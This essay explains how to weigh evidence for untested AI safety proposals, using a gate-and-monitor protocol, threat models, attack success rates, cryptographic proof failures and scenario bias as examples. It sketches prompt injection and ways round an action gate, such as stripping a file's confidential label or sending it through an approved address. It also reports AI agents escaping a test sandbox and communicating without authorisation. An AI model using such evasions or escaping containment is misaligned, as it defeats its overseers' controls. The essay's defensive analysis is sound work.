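# What evidence should count before trusting an unimplemented AI safety proposal

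## What an unimplemented safety proposal contains and what has to be judged

An unimplemented AI safety proposal is a design for making AI systems safe that someone has described, and perhaps formalised, but nobody has built and attacked. Some proposals cover a single mechanism, such as a check on the actions of an AI agent, which is a model that uses tools to do things like send email, edit records or move money. Others lay out a whole new way of training a system. University groups, companies, nonprofit laboratories and lone authors publish these proposals, and reviewers, funders, engineers and officials then have to decide what to do with them when they can inspect only the document.

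An unimplemented safety proposal usually contains an architecture, meaning the components and how they connect. It often has a formalism, meaning the definitions, model and theorems in which the author states the safety claim. It nearly always has illustrative scenarios, usually chosen by the author, in which the design behaves as intended. The better proposals also include a threat model and a frank list of limits. A paper from November 2026 has all of these except theorems.

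### A specimen: the safe-stop protocol

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) sets out a broad framework for judging whether an AI system is just. Most of it concerns fairness, appeals and accountability. Its safety design, the First-Principle Safe-Stop Protocol (FPSSP), is based on one rule: an AI agent must not take actions with outside consequences beyond boundaries that people authorised in advance. Ahn models the rule on Genesis, where the first humans may eat from every tree in the garden but one, and says the analogy proves nothing about software.

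FPSSP has five components. A working AI does the task. A separate monitor checks each action it proposes against a written policy. A gate controls which actions, such as payments or file transfers, reach the outside world. A fallback controller brings the system to a "safe state", which differs by field: in an office application it may mean revoking access, while in a vehicle it means a restricted mode under a verified backup, since cutting the power to a moving car is not safe. The last component handles audit logs, alerts and human approval for a restart. The working AI does not control the gate, so fooling the AI should not be enough to get a forbidden action out. Engineers have long paired an untrusted controller with a monitor and a backup, an approach called runtime assurance. Ahn claims novelty for the traceable chain from a protected right to an enforceable rule, a log entry and a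 remedy, but not for the switch itself.

The formalism is short. Given the observed state *s*, a proposed action *a* and a signed policy Π, the gate computes *G*(*s*, *a*, Π), which takes one of three values: ALLOW, HOLD or DENY. An allowed action goes ahead only if the policy is current, the authorisation is valid, the gate has evaluated every critical condition, and the check and the action happen as one indivisible step. HOLD lets nothing out while the system gathers missing context. DENY blocks the action and, above a set severity, triggers the safe state. An "unknown" must never slide silently into ALLOW when the action is risky and irreversible. Ahn then lists five obligations:

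- O1: no critical prohibited action goes through under a covered policy.
- O2: every external operation in scope passes through the same gate.
- O3: nobody without authority can change the policy or get round its version check.
- O4: after detecting a critical violation, the system reaches a safe state within a time limit fixed for the field.
- O5: a restart needs approval from someone in a separate role, a verified fix and auditable records.

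Ahn accurately calls these "design obligations, not proven theorems". O1 is more or less the whole safety claim. It specifies what a finished gate would have to achieve, but gives no reason yet to think that any gate will achieve it. O1 also applies only "under a covered policy", so it excludes any harm that nobody wrote a rule for.

Three of the scenarios concern a recruitment tool, a patent-search assistant and a system that ranks welfare applicants. They illustrate the wider justice framework, and none involves an attacker. The example that most directly illustrates the gate is also set in a patent office. Policy PAT-001 forbids sending unpublished applications to unapproved addresses. If a document is classified "confidential" and the destination is not on the approved list, the gate returns DENY, the document goes to an isolated queue, the assistant loses its outbound access and an officer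 gets an alert. A milder policy, PAT-002, only withholds unsupported citations. Ahn acknowledges that no patent office has run any of this.

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and what the author assumes the attacker cannot reach. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), organises its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In Ahn's threat model, the attacker can influence prompts, retrieved documents, the model's outputs and the ordinary model process, and may forge tool results, steal access tokens or suppress logs. Ahn offers no unconditional guarantee if the attacker also takes over the gate or the key that signs the policy. The deployer has to complete this part of the threat model for each deployment by stating whether an attacker could reach the gate or the key.

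Ahn reports no prototype, blocking rate or measured delay. The paper contains a detailed test plan covering prompt injection, tampered policies, fabricated tool responses, network failures and harm from the stop itself, and Ahn states that "These are required tests, not performed tests." That openness makes the paper a fair example of an unimplemented proposal. Other papers need more careful reading to see what was tested. ElBendary (2026), in *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening*, proposes six constraints on multi-agent systems and argues for seven propositions about them, without formal proofs. According to the abstract, a case study in résumé screening "demonstrates" policy-compliant outcomes under adversarial conditions. But the case study was never run. It describes what the constraints ought to do, and ElBendary's conclusion lists a prototype and adversarial testing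 as future work.

### The vocabulary of attacks and tests

An **adversarial example** is an input that someone has changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. For instance, someone might change a few pixels in a photograph of a stop sign so that a classifier labels it a speed limit sign.

**Prompt injection** is text planted in material an AI system reads, which the system follows as if it were an instruction from its user. ElBendary's scenario is the standard case, in which a line in a résumé tells the screening tool to override its criteria. A **jailbreak** is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, for instance by asking a chatbot to play a character who explains how to make a weapon. People often confuse the two. The software developer and blogger Willison (2024) objected when a 106-page report on attacks classified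 jailbreaking as prompt injection. The distinction matters because the attacker is different in each case and a defense may address only one of them. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, lists injected instructions as the first threat and excludes jailbreaks, in the sense of coaxing out forbidden text, because the design governs an agent's actions and not the text a model produces.

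A **static test** uses a fixed set of attacks collected without regard to the defense, such as running FPSSP against a list of injection strings published years earlier. In an **adaptive attack**, someone who knows how the finished defense works designs an attack against it. Someone who had read PAT-001 would see that it depends on a label and a list, and would try to get the text to the gate without its "confidential" label or send it out through an approved address. A test using old injection strings would be unlikely to cover either method.

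The usual score is the **attack success rate**, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker gets the intended result. The two denominators can give very different rates. If an attacker tries ten injected messages on each of 20 tasks and succeeds exactly once on each of 12 tasks, the rate is 6 percent of attempts (12 of 200) but 60 percent of tasks (12 of 20). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions drawn from these rates compare unlike things or rest on measurements of low validity. Ahn's planned version at least defines the rate, as prohibited attempts that cause a prohibited side effect divided by all prohibited attempts. The tester would check what happened outside the system as well as what the model wrote.

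"Unimplemented" is a matter of degree. Tallam wrote the core of the policy engine and ran it on synthetic cases. The engine computed the correct permissions for all 5,000 randomly generated chains of delegated authority. When Tallam deleted single records from the audit log, the basic version detected 88.2 percent of the deletions, and adding a safeguard already prescribed by the design raised this to 100 percent. But Tallam simulated the agent and the surrounding infrastructure, so these results are weak evidence of how a complete system would withstand an attacker. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, went further. They built a prototype, treated the model itself as an adversary with full knowledge of the safety rules, and reported an attack success rate of zero across the scenarios they evaluated. However, they also designed those scenarios, and their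 threat model excludes any attacker who can bypass the checking component or rewrite its rules.

### Five things that "trust" can mean

People who disagree about whether to trust a proposal are quite often answering different questions.

The least demanding question is whether the proposal is worth discussing. Its claim has to be clear enough to be proved wrong, and it has to add something to earlier work. A careful reader can settle this from the document alone. FPSSP passes, probably comfortably, because it has named obligations, a comparison with earlier designs and a description of the results that would count against it.

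Funders risk money and some researchers' time to gain information, so even a design that is unlikely to work can deserve a grant if a cheap test would settle an open question. Ahn's test plan considerably strengthens the case for funding because it is specific enough for a laboratory to estimate the cost. Researchers would compare an application that only filters outputs with the same application behind a gate and, where the comparison makes technical sense, with a runtime assurance baseline. They would choose the main measures before starting.

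Building a proposal also requires parts specified closely enough to code and surrounding software with places to attach them. Tallam's design calls for intervention at seven points in an agent's run, from forming a plan to writing the audit record. Existing agent software always exposes the point where an action goes out, but few systems expose the point where the plan forms. By Tallam's own account, a team that can only intercept outgoing actions gets a fraction of the protection. FPSSP also has a dependency, since PAT-001 is useless until something has correctly marked the document as confidential.

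Deploying a design as one safeguard among several is the first use on this list that exposes outsiders to its mistakes. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, recommend overlapping guardrails that reinforce one another. For this use, the operator needs results from adaptive attacks and needs to know how often the safeguard blocks legitimate work, what harm a stop can do, and whether the safeguard fails in the same cases as the others, because two filters that miss the same things are not much better than one. Lu and Bengio describe an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test through a flaw in the service that installed software packages. OpenAI had observed unauthorised communication among the agents in May 2026 but did not recognise the wider risk, and security monitoring, the second layer, set off the broader investigation only on July 19.

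Relying on a design alone means that nothing else catches what it misses. The evidence then has to cover every attacker the operator is likely to meet, and the design's assumptions as well as its mechanism. Tallam disclaims this use, calling the architecture "a necessary layer, not a sufficient one". Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single layer could justify being relied on alone. Their example is a service robot that visits patients' rooms. The system can check whether a plan fits the caregiver's instructions before the robot senses anything, but it can check whether a room is open to the robot only after the sensors report, and whether the motion is safe only while the robot moves. The argument is not backed by experiments, but if it is right, relying on one check is a mistake however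 well that check performs in tests.

Decisions further down this list need more evidence, mainly because errors become more expensive and harder to undo. The order is not perfect (a large grant can cost more than a small prototype), but it can help officials avoid a common mistake, which is deciding to deploy a design because experts find it promising. The experts' view suggests that the design may be worth discussing or funding, but it is almost no evidence about whether to deploy it.

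### Two worries that pull in opposite directions

One worry is that untested defenses have usually failed once competent people attacked them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports adaptive attacks that bypass defenses against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. A design that nobody has attacked has yet to address this worry, because its scenarios come from someone who wants it to work, and real attackers need not follow them. People with this worry would give an unimplemented proposal very little credit, even if its formalism is elegant.

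The opposite worry is that such a standard would rule out work on systems that do not exist yet, where nobody can run the decisive test. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI that predicts the consequences of actions without having any stake in them. It proves, under stated assumptions, that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous version. One stage of the design, which separates facts about the world from things people have merely claimed, exists only as a list of requirements. Another requirement, that training should never favour a predictor for the effects its answers have on the world, is "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior", according to the paper. If reviewers waited for attack results before taking such work seriously, serious thinking about a dangerous system would start only after somebody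 had built it. Bensalem and colleagues add that testing has limits even for existing agents, since nobody can list all the ways an agent might fail.

Both worries are reasonable, but how much each one matters depends on the proposal. The second is a weak reason for not testing a design that people could test today. FPSSP is such a design. Ahn points out that a team could use synthetic files, tagged for the purpose, to test the rule against leaking confidential documents, and nothing in the gate depends on a future advance in AI.

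## Restating the claim and reading the proof

Ahn's test plan is useful mainly because it names results that would count against the design. Many proposals make claims more like "the agent cannot be hijacked". No result can count against that claim until someone specifies what hijacking is, who is attempting it and how often it is allowed to succeed.

### A claim that could be false

A reviewer can usually rewrite such a promise in one standard form:

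For every attacker *a* in a stated set *A*, Pr(*H* | *a*) ≤ *e*.

Here *H* is a stated harm, *A* is the set of attackers that the threat model allows, and *e* is the highest probability of harm that the claim permits. The probability needs a unit, such as one task or one year of operation. Cryptographers have long written their claims this way. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) gives a typical example, in which an adversary with a time limit *t* and *q* queries wins if its probability of identifying which of two messages was encrypted exceeds 1/2 by a stated margin.

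Take an assistant that reads a company's email and can send files. "The agent cannot be hijacked" might become:

> The probability that the assistant sends a file labelled "confidential" to an address that is not on the approved list is at most 1 in 10,000 per task, for every attacker who knows the whole design and can send the company any number of emails, but cannot alter the gate, its policy or the labels on files.

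This claim is much narrower than the original, and anyone can refute it by finding an email that gets a confidential file out in one task out of a hundred. It does not cover an attacker who makes the assistant delete a calendar, summarise a contract falsely, or send a file out through an approved address. If the company runs 10,000 tasks a day and an attacker can reach all of them, a rate of 1 in 10,000 allows about one leak a day. An author may well object that the rewritten claim misses the point, but must then say what *H*, *A* or *e* should have been.

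Because the claim holds "for every" attacker in *A*, a single attacker who succeeds more often than *e* refutes it, and no number of failed attacks can prove it. Suppose testers try one malicious email 300 times and it never works. If the runs are independent, the testers can be about 95 percent confident that this email succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. For the same confidence about a rate of 1 in 10,000, they would need roughly 30,000 clean runs. Even then, the result would apply only to that email, and the attacker could write a different one.

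A proof can cover every attacker in *A*, including those using attacks nobody has thought of yet, whereas an illustrative scenario covers only one case. But the proof applies only to the model, which is the mathematical description of the system, the attacker and their surroundings. If the model assumes that every file is labeled correctly, the theorem can be true and the assistant can still send out a merger agreement that a clerk has mislabeled.

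### Reading a theorem in order

Most reviewers will not follow a long derivation line by line, and cryptographers often don't either. Koblitz and Menezes complain that conference papers usually put the security proof in an appendix, which referees need not read. A reviewer can still learn a lot by asking what the author proved, about which object, under which assumptions, who has checked each assumption, and whether the author assumed the conclusion. The order matters because a bad early answer can make the later questions pointless.

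A reviewer should start by putting real numbers into the theorem's conclusion and comparing the result with the rewritten claim. The Blum-Blum-Shub generator, for example, produces random-looking bits by repeatedly squaring large numbers. Its theorem concerned how many bits a user can safely take at each step as the numbers grow without limit, but some people took it to mean that 9 bits per step was safe with 768-bit numbers. Koblitz and Menezes put that size into the best concrete versions of the theorem and found that one version guaranteed security only against attackers with a negative amount of computing time, so it ruled out no real attack.

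The next check is whether the proof describes the system that people will use. When two Bluetooth devices pair, they agree on a secret key by exchanging points on a curve, each with an *x* and a *y* coordinate. Both devices then display a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match, which should expose an intruder who swapped the points. In 2009 Lindell published what he called a "rigorous proof of security" for this procedure. As Koblitz and Menezes recount, Lindell's version computed the six digits from the whole points, while real devices used only the *x* coordinates. Nine years later Biham and Neumann replaced each *y* with zero in transit. The displays still matched, and a quarter of the time both devices settled on a key of zero, which the intruder knew. The attack worked on every Bluetooth implementation and did not depend on a mistake in Lindell's derivation.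 For an unimplemented proposal, this check can only be provisional, because the system that people will deploy does not exist yet.

Authors list some assumptions and leave others in the description of the system, where they are easy to miss. A cryptographer writes "Bob sends Alice a group element" and then proves things about group elements, but a dishonest Bob can send something else, and Alice may not check. Krawczyk based a key-exchange protocol on an existing one but removed a checking step because his new proof did not seem to need it. The original designers had included that step to stop a known attack, and some versions of Krawczyk's protocol were vulnerable to it.

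In AI proposals, the assumption to look for is often the one that connects a model's output to the formalism. Wu and colleagues prove by induction that an agent that starts in a safe state never reaches an unsafe one. At each step, their checker either blocks the proposed action, leaving the state unchanged, or finds the action consistent with the safety rules and allows it. When an action is allowed, the proof that the new state is safe depends on assuming that the real action matches the checked formula and has no side effects outside the model. Wu and colleagues state this assumption openly. They also call the translation of open-ended language into logic an active research problem, and an attacker would target that translation because the theorem doesn't cover it.

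Assumptions are easy to state, so a reviewer also needs to know who has checked them. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require AI developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations of dangerous capabilities, justify each one, and submit the justifications to outside experts. For example, testers often give a model a simpler stand-in for a dangerous task and conclude from its failure that it could not do the real task. That follows only if there is no other way to do the real task. Barnett and Thiergart think that developers cannot currently justify many such assumptions, especially about AI systems acting on their own. Where the justification is missing, they say, nobody should draw conclusions beyond the specific tests.

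The same discipline suits a theorem. For the email assistant, the list might begin like this:

| Assumption | Who could check it | What a real check would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Every outgoing message passes through the gate | An engineer with access to the network settings | Looking for other ways out, such as calendar invitations |
| Confidential files carry the right label | The staff who manage the files | Auditing a random sample by hand |
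| Approved addresses belong to trusted people | The account administrator | Comparing the list with current staff and contractors |
| Outsiders cannot change the policy | A hired penetration tester | Trying to steal the signing key |

For most unimplemented proposals, a column headed "who has checked it" would have "nobody yet" in every row. This is not a failing, but a funder or official should see it.

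Last, the theorem may be empty. The blog post *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010) has a story about a researcher called Gerry, who believed that a formula captured the security of an operating system. A colleague showed that the formula was a theorem of set theory, true of any function. Gerry, unembarrassed, answered that they would have to find another formula to prove. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, mentions the extreme case, a proof that X is as secure as X.

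One way to catch this is to try the definition on a system that everybody knows is unsafe. If an assistant that forwards every file to anyone who asks would satisfy the formula, the formula does not rule out leaks. In AI proposals, the more likely form of the problem is a theorem that assumes a monitor can recognise every harmful action and concludes that no harmful action gets through. Ahn's obligation O1, that no critical prohibited action goes through, would become such a theorem if someone "proved" it by assuming that the gate always judges correctly. Wu and colleagues' result comes close to this but is not empty, because it reduces a question about everything a model might do to one about a small, fixed set of actions, whose translations people can audit by hand.

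### Where the proof of OCB2 went wrong

OCB2 is a method of encrypting messages so that nobody without the key can read them or alter them unnoticed. Rogaway published it in 2004 with a security proof, and the International Organization for Standardization included it in a standard in 2009. Other cryptographers studied the OCB family closely and trusted it. In 2018, Minematsu and Inoue showed in *An Analysis of Parallelizable Authenticated Encryption* that an attacker who obtains the encryption of one suitable message can always forge another.

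A cipher such as AES scrambles one 128-bit block at a time. To handle longer messages, OCB2 combines each block with a secret mask that depends on the block's position. For every block except the last, it adds the mask before and after enciphering, a mode called XEX. For the last block, and for the tag that lets the recipient detect tampering, it adds the mask only before enciphering, a mode called XE.

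Rogaway's proof had two main parts. One showed that the masked cipher behaves like an ideal cipher as long as its user obeys two rules: never run XE backwards, and never use the same mask in both modes. The other showed that OCB2 would be secure if it were built on an ideal masked cipher. Together they prove the theorem, provided that OCB2 always obeys the rules.

The two halves of the proof can be combined only if no mask is used in both XE and XEX, and an attacker can break that rule. When someone encrypts a two-block message, the block in position 1 is an ordinary block and goes through XEX. The attacker can then submit a one-block ciphertext for decryption under the same nonce (a number that the sender uses only once). Position 1 now holds the last block, so the recipient's software uses XE there with the same mask.

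The attack itself takes a few lines. Write *E* for enciphering under the secret key and ⊕ for bitwise addition, in which anything added to itself cancels out. *L* is a secret value computed from the nonce, and λ is a fixed public block. The masks for positions 1 and 2 are 2*L* and 4*L*, and the tag of a one-block message uses the mask 2*L* ⊕ 4*L*. (The multiplication is of a special kind, but the argument needs only the additions.)

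1. The attacker obtains the encryption of a two-block message consisting of λ and any block *M*. The ciphertext blocks are *C*₁ = 2*L* ⊕ *E*(2*L* ⊕ λ) and *C*₂ = *M* ⊕ *E*(4*L* ⊕ λ). Since the attacker knows *M*, adding it to *C*₂ reveals *E*(4*L* ⊕ λ).
2. The attacker submits the single block *C*₁ ⊕ λ, with *E*(4*L* ⊕ λ) as its tag.
3. The recipient's software treats this as a last block and decrypts it by adding *E*(2*L* ⊕ λ), which leaves 2*L* ⊕ λ.
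4. The software computes the tag that this message ought to have, *E*(2*L* ⊕ 4*L* ⊕ 2*L* ⊕ λ). The two copies of 2*L* cancel, leaving *E*(4*L* ⊕ λ). The tags match, and the software accepts a message that nobody sent.

The attack works regardless of the cipher's strength. An attacker who sees the decrypted forgery also learns *L* and can use it, through further steps, to forge messages of their choice. Within weeks, Poettering and Iwata showed how to recover the contents of other people's messages too. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) combines the four researchers' results, and the ISO group responsible for the standard told users to stop using OCB2.

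Rogaway had written the two rules down, but for 14 years nobody checked that OCB2 obeys them during decryption. Minematsu and Inoue point out that the 2004 paper covered this step only briefly. Under its definition of forgery, the check for whether the attacker had won also took place outside the formal game, so the rules were never applied to the recipient's own decryption. The repair is to use XEX for the last block too, which requires only one extra addition per message. Minematsu and Inoue's slides end with the lesson that proof quality is important and that active checking by third parties is even more important.

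This attack does not work on the later version, OCB3, but its proof also had a gap. Liénard and Lafitte, in *A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces*, trace the problem partly to a condition the proof left implicit. When users choose short nonces, the condition can fail, and they lose secrecy and protection against tampering until they change the key.

### Bugs in three verified systems

Formal verification goes further than a proof on paper. Programmers write a specification of what their code should do and a proof that the code does it, and software checks every step of the proof. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports a search of more than eight months that found 16 bugs in three research prototypes built this way: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three keep copies of data consistent across several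 machines.

| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer: the code that connects the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | A line break inside a client's request made Verdi's server treat one command as several |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet still passed verification after the researchers disabled its protection against duplicate requests |
| Verification tools | 3 | After the proving program crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that any program had passed |
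| The core protocols | 0 | None |

Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. Verdi's command bug resembles prompt injection, since the server treated data as an instruction. One of Chapar's bugs was like a small empty theorem, because a safety check tested a condition that the program had just confirmed and so could never fail.

IronFleet's developers rejected the complaint about duplicate requests. They knew the specification did not cover duplicates and did not think it had to. Fonseca and colleagues replied that most programmers would expect protection against duplicates. Two groups of experts had read the same precise specification and understood its guarantees differently, which is a good reason to ask a proposal's author to state the claim in ordinary words as well as in symbols.

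Fonseca and colleagues recommend looking for gaps of this kind by breaking the code on purpose and checking whether verification fails. Their change to IronFleet touched only seven lines. A reviewer can do something similar on paper by crossing out one component of a design and rereading the proof. If the proof is still valid, the theorem is no evidence that the component does anything.

In an unimplemented proposal, the shim layer has not been written yet. For the email assistant, it would include the code that turns the model's output into a formal action, looks up a file's label and sends the message. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, which is about the protocol that Verdi implements, argues that a verified design does not prevent bugs in the code that people or language models later write from it. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in this claim,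 but the 11 shim-layer bugs are good evidence for it.

### What machine checking removes

A machine check would probably have caught the flaw in OCB2. Proof-checking software lets an author use an earlier result only after showing that its conditions hold, and nobody could have shown that OCB2 keeps its masks separate. But it would have accepted Lindell's Bluetooth proof, which reasoned correctly about the wrong protocol.

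AI systems now often write machine-checked proofs. If the checker accepts a proof, the theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions, regardless of who or what wrote the steps. People still have to decide whether those definitions and assumptions describe the system they care about, and easier proof-writing could give them more of this work. For example, a team whose first formula turns out to be meaningless, as Gerry's did, can have a machine look for another one that it can prove.

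The checking software must also be trusted, though the record here is fairly reassuring. Fonseca and colleagues found critical bugs in the tools surrounding the verifiers and in the handling of errors, but none in the parts of the verifiers that reason about proofs. A simple precaution is to give the whole set-up a statement known to be false and confirm that the statement is rejected.

Missing assumptions are harder to catch. Koblitz and Menezes describe the analysis that TLS 1.3, a protocol that secures internet connections, had received by 2019, including a machine-checked proof, an automated search for attacks and several proofs by hand, all covering a mode in which the two sides already share a key. In March 2019 Drucker and Gueron found an attack on that mode, in which an intruder misleads one side about whom it is talking to. They identified gaps in the automated search and the proofs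 by hand, and warned that automatic tools can go wrong when the underlying model leaves out an assumption.

### The dispute over "provable security"

Cryptographers have argued for two decades about how much confidence a security proof should add. *Another look at "provable security"* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2007) argued that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics is often of limited relevance to cryptography and frequently leads to confusing and misleading papers. The Journal of Cryptology's *Editor's Note* (2007) acknowledged that some cryptographers thought the paper unsuitable for the journal. *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (Goldreich, 2006) had already called the paper's claims "utterly wrong" and accused Koblitz and Menezes of basic philosophical errors. Koblitz took the criticism to a wider audience of mathematicians in 2007, and Goldreich, Barak, Katz and Krawczyk replied in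 letters (blog post, *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography*, 2007).

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Koblitz and Menezes do not want to abolish proofs, and they quote with approval Katz's remark that rejecting them for falling short of pure mathematics would be "snobbery at its purest". They would rather call them "arguments", because "proof" suggests certainty to outsiders and discourages them from reading further. Bellare and Rogaway, who did much to popularise the method, were just as worried about quality and wrote that many proofs in cryptography had become "essentially unverifiable".

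They differ over what the failures mean. Koblitz and Menezes list ten well-known proofs, all for practically important types of protocol, in which later researchers found mistakes. The mistake in the proof for OAEP, an encryption method, went unnoticed for seven years. They say that the advocates, Goldreich among them, treat rigorous proof as the only route to a firm guarantee and everything else as guesswork. They argue that anyone who holds that view cannot dismiss the errors. They admit that a flawed proof does not always mean a broken system. Sometimes the author can repair it, sometimes a weaker theorem survives, and sometimes, as with OCB2, there is a practical attack. They recommend assuming the worst until someone finds out which is the case.

 

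Bernstein observes that neither advocates nor critics of proofs have established the failure rates of systems with and without them. Advocates offer anecdotes about attacks that a proof would have excluded, and critics list "provably secure" systems that failed. Suppose 10 out of 100 designs with proofs failed within ten years. That would be a good record if 40 out of 100 similar designs without proofs had failed, and a poor one if only 5 had. Bernstein does measure failure rates among entries to a US government competition for new encryption methods, but he compares ways of selecting entries and does not separate those with proofs from those without.

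Verified software has the same gap in its record. Fonseca and colleagues sampled 555 known bugs in four unverified systems and found that 12 were in the core protocols. They found no protocol bugs in the verified systems. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are larger, have far more users and were searched for bugs in a different way. Jones (2017), in a mailing-list post titled *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, adds that the fair comparison is with systems checked by other techniques, and asks which technique gives the most reliable software for the same resources. Until someone answers that, a reviewer has no sound basis for saying that a proof reduces the risk of failure by any particular amount.

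### What formalism is good for

Even without a failure rate, there are good reasons to want a proof. It can remove a whole class of attack, which testing cannot do when the class is unlimited. Suppose an engineer proves that the email assistant has no way to send a file except through the gate, and that the gate looks only at the label and the address. If the assumptions hold, the wording of a malicious email no longer matters, however persuasive it is. Testers can stop collecting clever emails and spend their time on mislabelled files and badly chosen addresses. Koblitz and Menezes accept this benefit, and add that trouble in completing a proof can point to a real weakness in the design. (Attackers benefit as well, since a proof tells them where not to bother looking.)

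The verified systems show the benefit in practice. Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for protocol bugs, which are common in this kind of software, and found none. They attribute this to redundancy, since a verified component can violate its specified properties only if a programmer makes a mistake in the code and someone makes a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier.

However, designers sometimes change a system to make a proof work, and Koblitz and Menezes warn that the added complexity can create vulnerabilities that the model doesn't cover, such as leaking secrets through how long a computation takes. It helps to ask an author which parts of a design are there only for the proof.

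A written proof also gives other people something definite to check. Inoue and Minematsu discovered the attack on OCB2 while rereading Rogaway's proof for educational purposes. They noticed a small gap in the proof and tried to fix it, because they believed OCB2 was secure. After several attempts, they found forgeries instead.

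## Weighing scenarios and attacking the idea on paper

Scenarios are usually the most readable part of a proposal, and they may be the only part a busy reviewer remembers. Anyone who follows Ahn's patent-office example understands what the gate is for. Writing it also forced Ahn to check that the parts fit together. Authors sometimes find that they can't finish a scenario because one component needs information that no other component supplies.

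A scenario is some evidence that the design is coherent and that the reader has understood it. It is very weak evidence that the design is sound, because someone with an unsound design could usually have written the same story. Suppose Rogaway had illustrated OCB2 in 2004 with a story in which a customer sends a payment order to a bank, a thief flips a few bits to change the amount, and the bank's software rejects the altered message. The software would have rejected that message in practice too, but OCB2 would still have been broken, because a real thief could have used the forgery that Minematsu and Inoue found 14 years later. Such a scenario is almost as probable if the proposal is unsound as if it is sound, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

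### How a story raises confidence

A scenario can also make a reviewer more confident than the evidence warrants. Koehler's *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) reviews experiments in which people were asked to explain or imagine a possibility, and concludes that they then became more confident it was true. Koehler argues that people doing this temporarily assume the possibility is true and ask how well it fits the evidence, giving less consideration to the alternatives. Someone reading an illustrative scenario does much the same thing by supposing the gate works and following what happens next.

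Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, measured the size of the effect in an experiment. They gave 307 students the files of two fire fighters, one successful and one not, with four answers from each on a test of risk-taking. Two of each fire fighter's answers were risky and two were cautious, so the files contained no link between risk-taking and success. Some students imagined that a particular link existed and wrote down why it might. Others explained two different possibilities in turn, and a control group did maths problems. All the students then rated the real relationship on a scale from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), with 7 meaning none, and estimated the correlation.

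| What the students explained | Average rating | Estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 8.24 | 0.32 |
| Why risk-takers would do worse | 5.87 | −0.17 |
| Why risk-taking would make no difference | 8.10 | 0.29 |
| Why risk-takers would do better | 10.12 | 0.65 |
| Two different possibilities (six groups) | 8.24 to 8.93 | 0.26 to 0.33 |

Students who saw the same uninformative files reached opposite conclusions depending on which story they had been told to write. They were about equally confident in their estimates either way, so a reviewer probably can't detect the effect by checking their own confidence.

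Imagining an outcome, even without explaining it, can make it seem more likely, though not always. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978, *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*) asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter win thought it more likely, and also having to explain the win made no difference. In a second experiment, students who imagined a good season for a college football team became more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but their predictions of the team's win-loss record did not change.

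The participants were students who had little at stake and knew little about what they were judging. An experienced security engineer may be harder to sway, though that is a guess. The remedy, explaining a second possibility, takes little enough effort to use anyway. In Hirt and Markman's experiment, it brought the ratings back to the control group's level, whichever two possibilities the students explained and in whichever order. In their third study, this worked only when the alternative seemed plausible. Before judging a design, a reviewer can therefore write a believable story in which it fails. For Ahn's rule, the story might be that a paralegal files a draft application under "general correspondence" and the assistant then emails it to the first person who asks.

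This exercise doesn't make anyone neutral, so a reviewer who already likes gates will still like them. The control group also saw a positive link that was not in the files, presumably because people already think of fire fighters as risk-takers. A second explanation only brought students back to that initial belief.

### What two other fields ask of scenarios

*Design Science in Information Systems Research* (Hevner, March and colleagues, 2004), a paper on designing software and methods for organisations, accepts scenarios as evaluation mainly for designs so novel that other kinds of evaluation may not be feasible. FPSSP would not qualify, because a team could test it today. The honest predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose has a better case. But a scenario is not stronger evidence just because nothing else is available, and authors are not the best judges of how novel their own work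 is.

Software engineers have a stricter practice, the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method, which Kazman, Klein and Clements (2000), in *ATAM*, developed at Carnegie Mellon University for judging a system's architecture. A team can use it before anyone has written the code. Applied to the email assistant, its nine steps would go roughly like this:

1. The evaluators explain the method to everyone taking part.
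2. The company's managers present their goals, such as spending less staff time on routine mail.
3. The architect presents the design.
4. The evaluators list the main approaches it relies on, such as a single gate for all outgoing messages.
5. With the architect, they build a "utility tree", which breaks vague goals like "secure" into specific scenarios and ranks them by importance and difficulty.
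6. They work through how the design would handle the highest-ranked scenarios.
7. A larger group of stakeholders brainstorms its own scenarios and votes on them.
8. The evaluators work through the winners in the same way.
9. They present the results.

The seventh step makes the biggest difference. Bass, Clements and Kazman expect 12 to 15 stakeholders for a large system that a business depends on. The stakeholders supply scenarios of ordinary use, likely changes, and extreme conditions meant to push the design until it breaks. A file clerk might ask what happens to a document with no label, and a security officer might ask about an approved contractor whose account has been stolen. If the group's favourite scenarios are missing from the architect's tree, the architect has probably overlooked something that matters to the people who will use the system.

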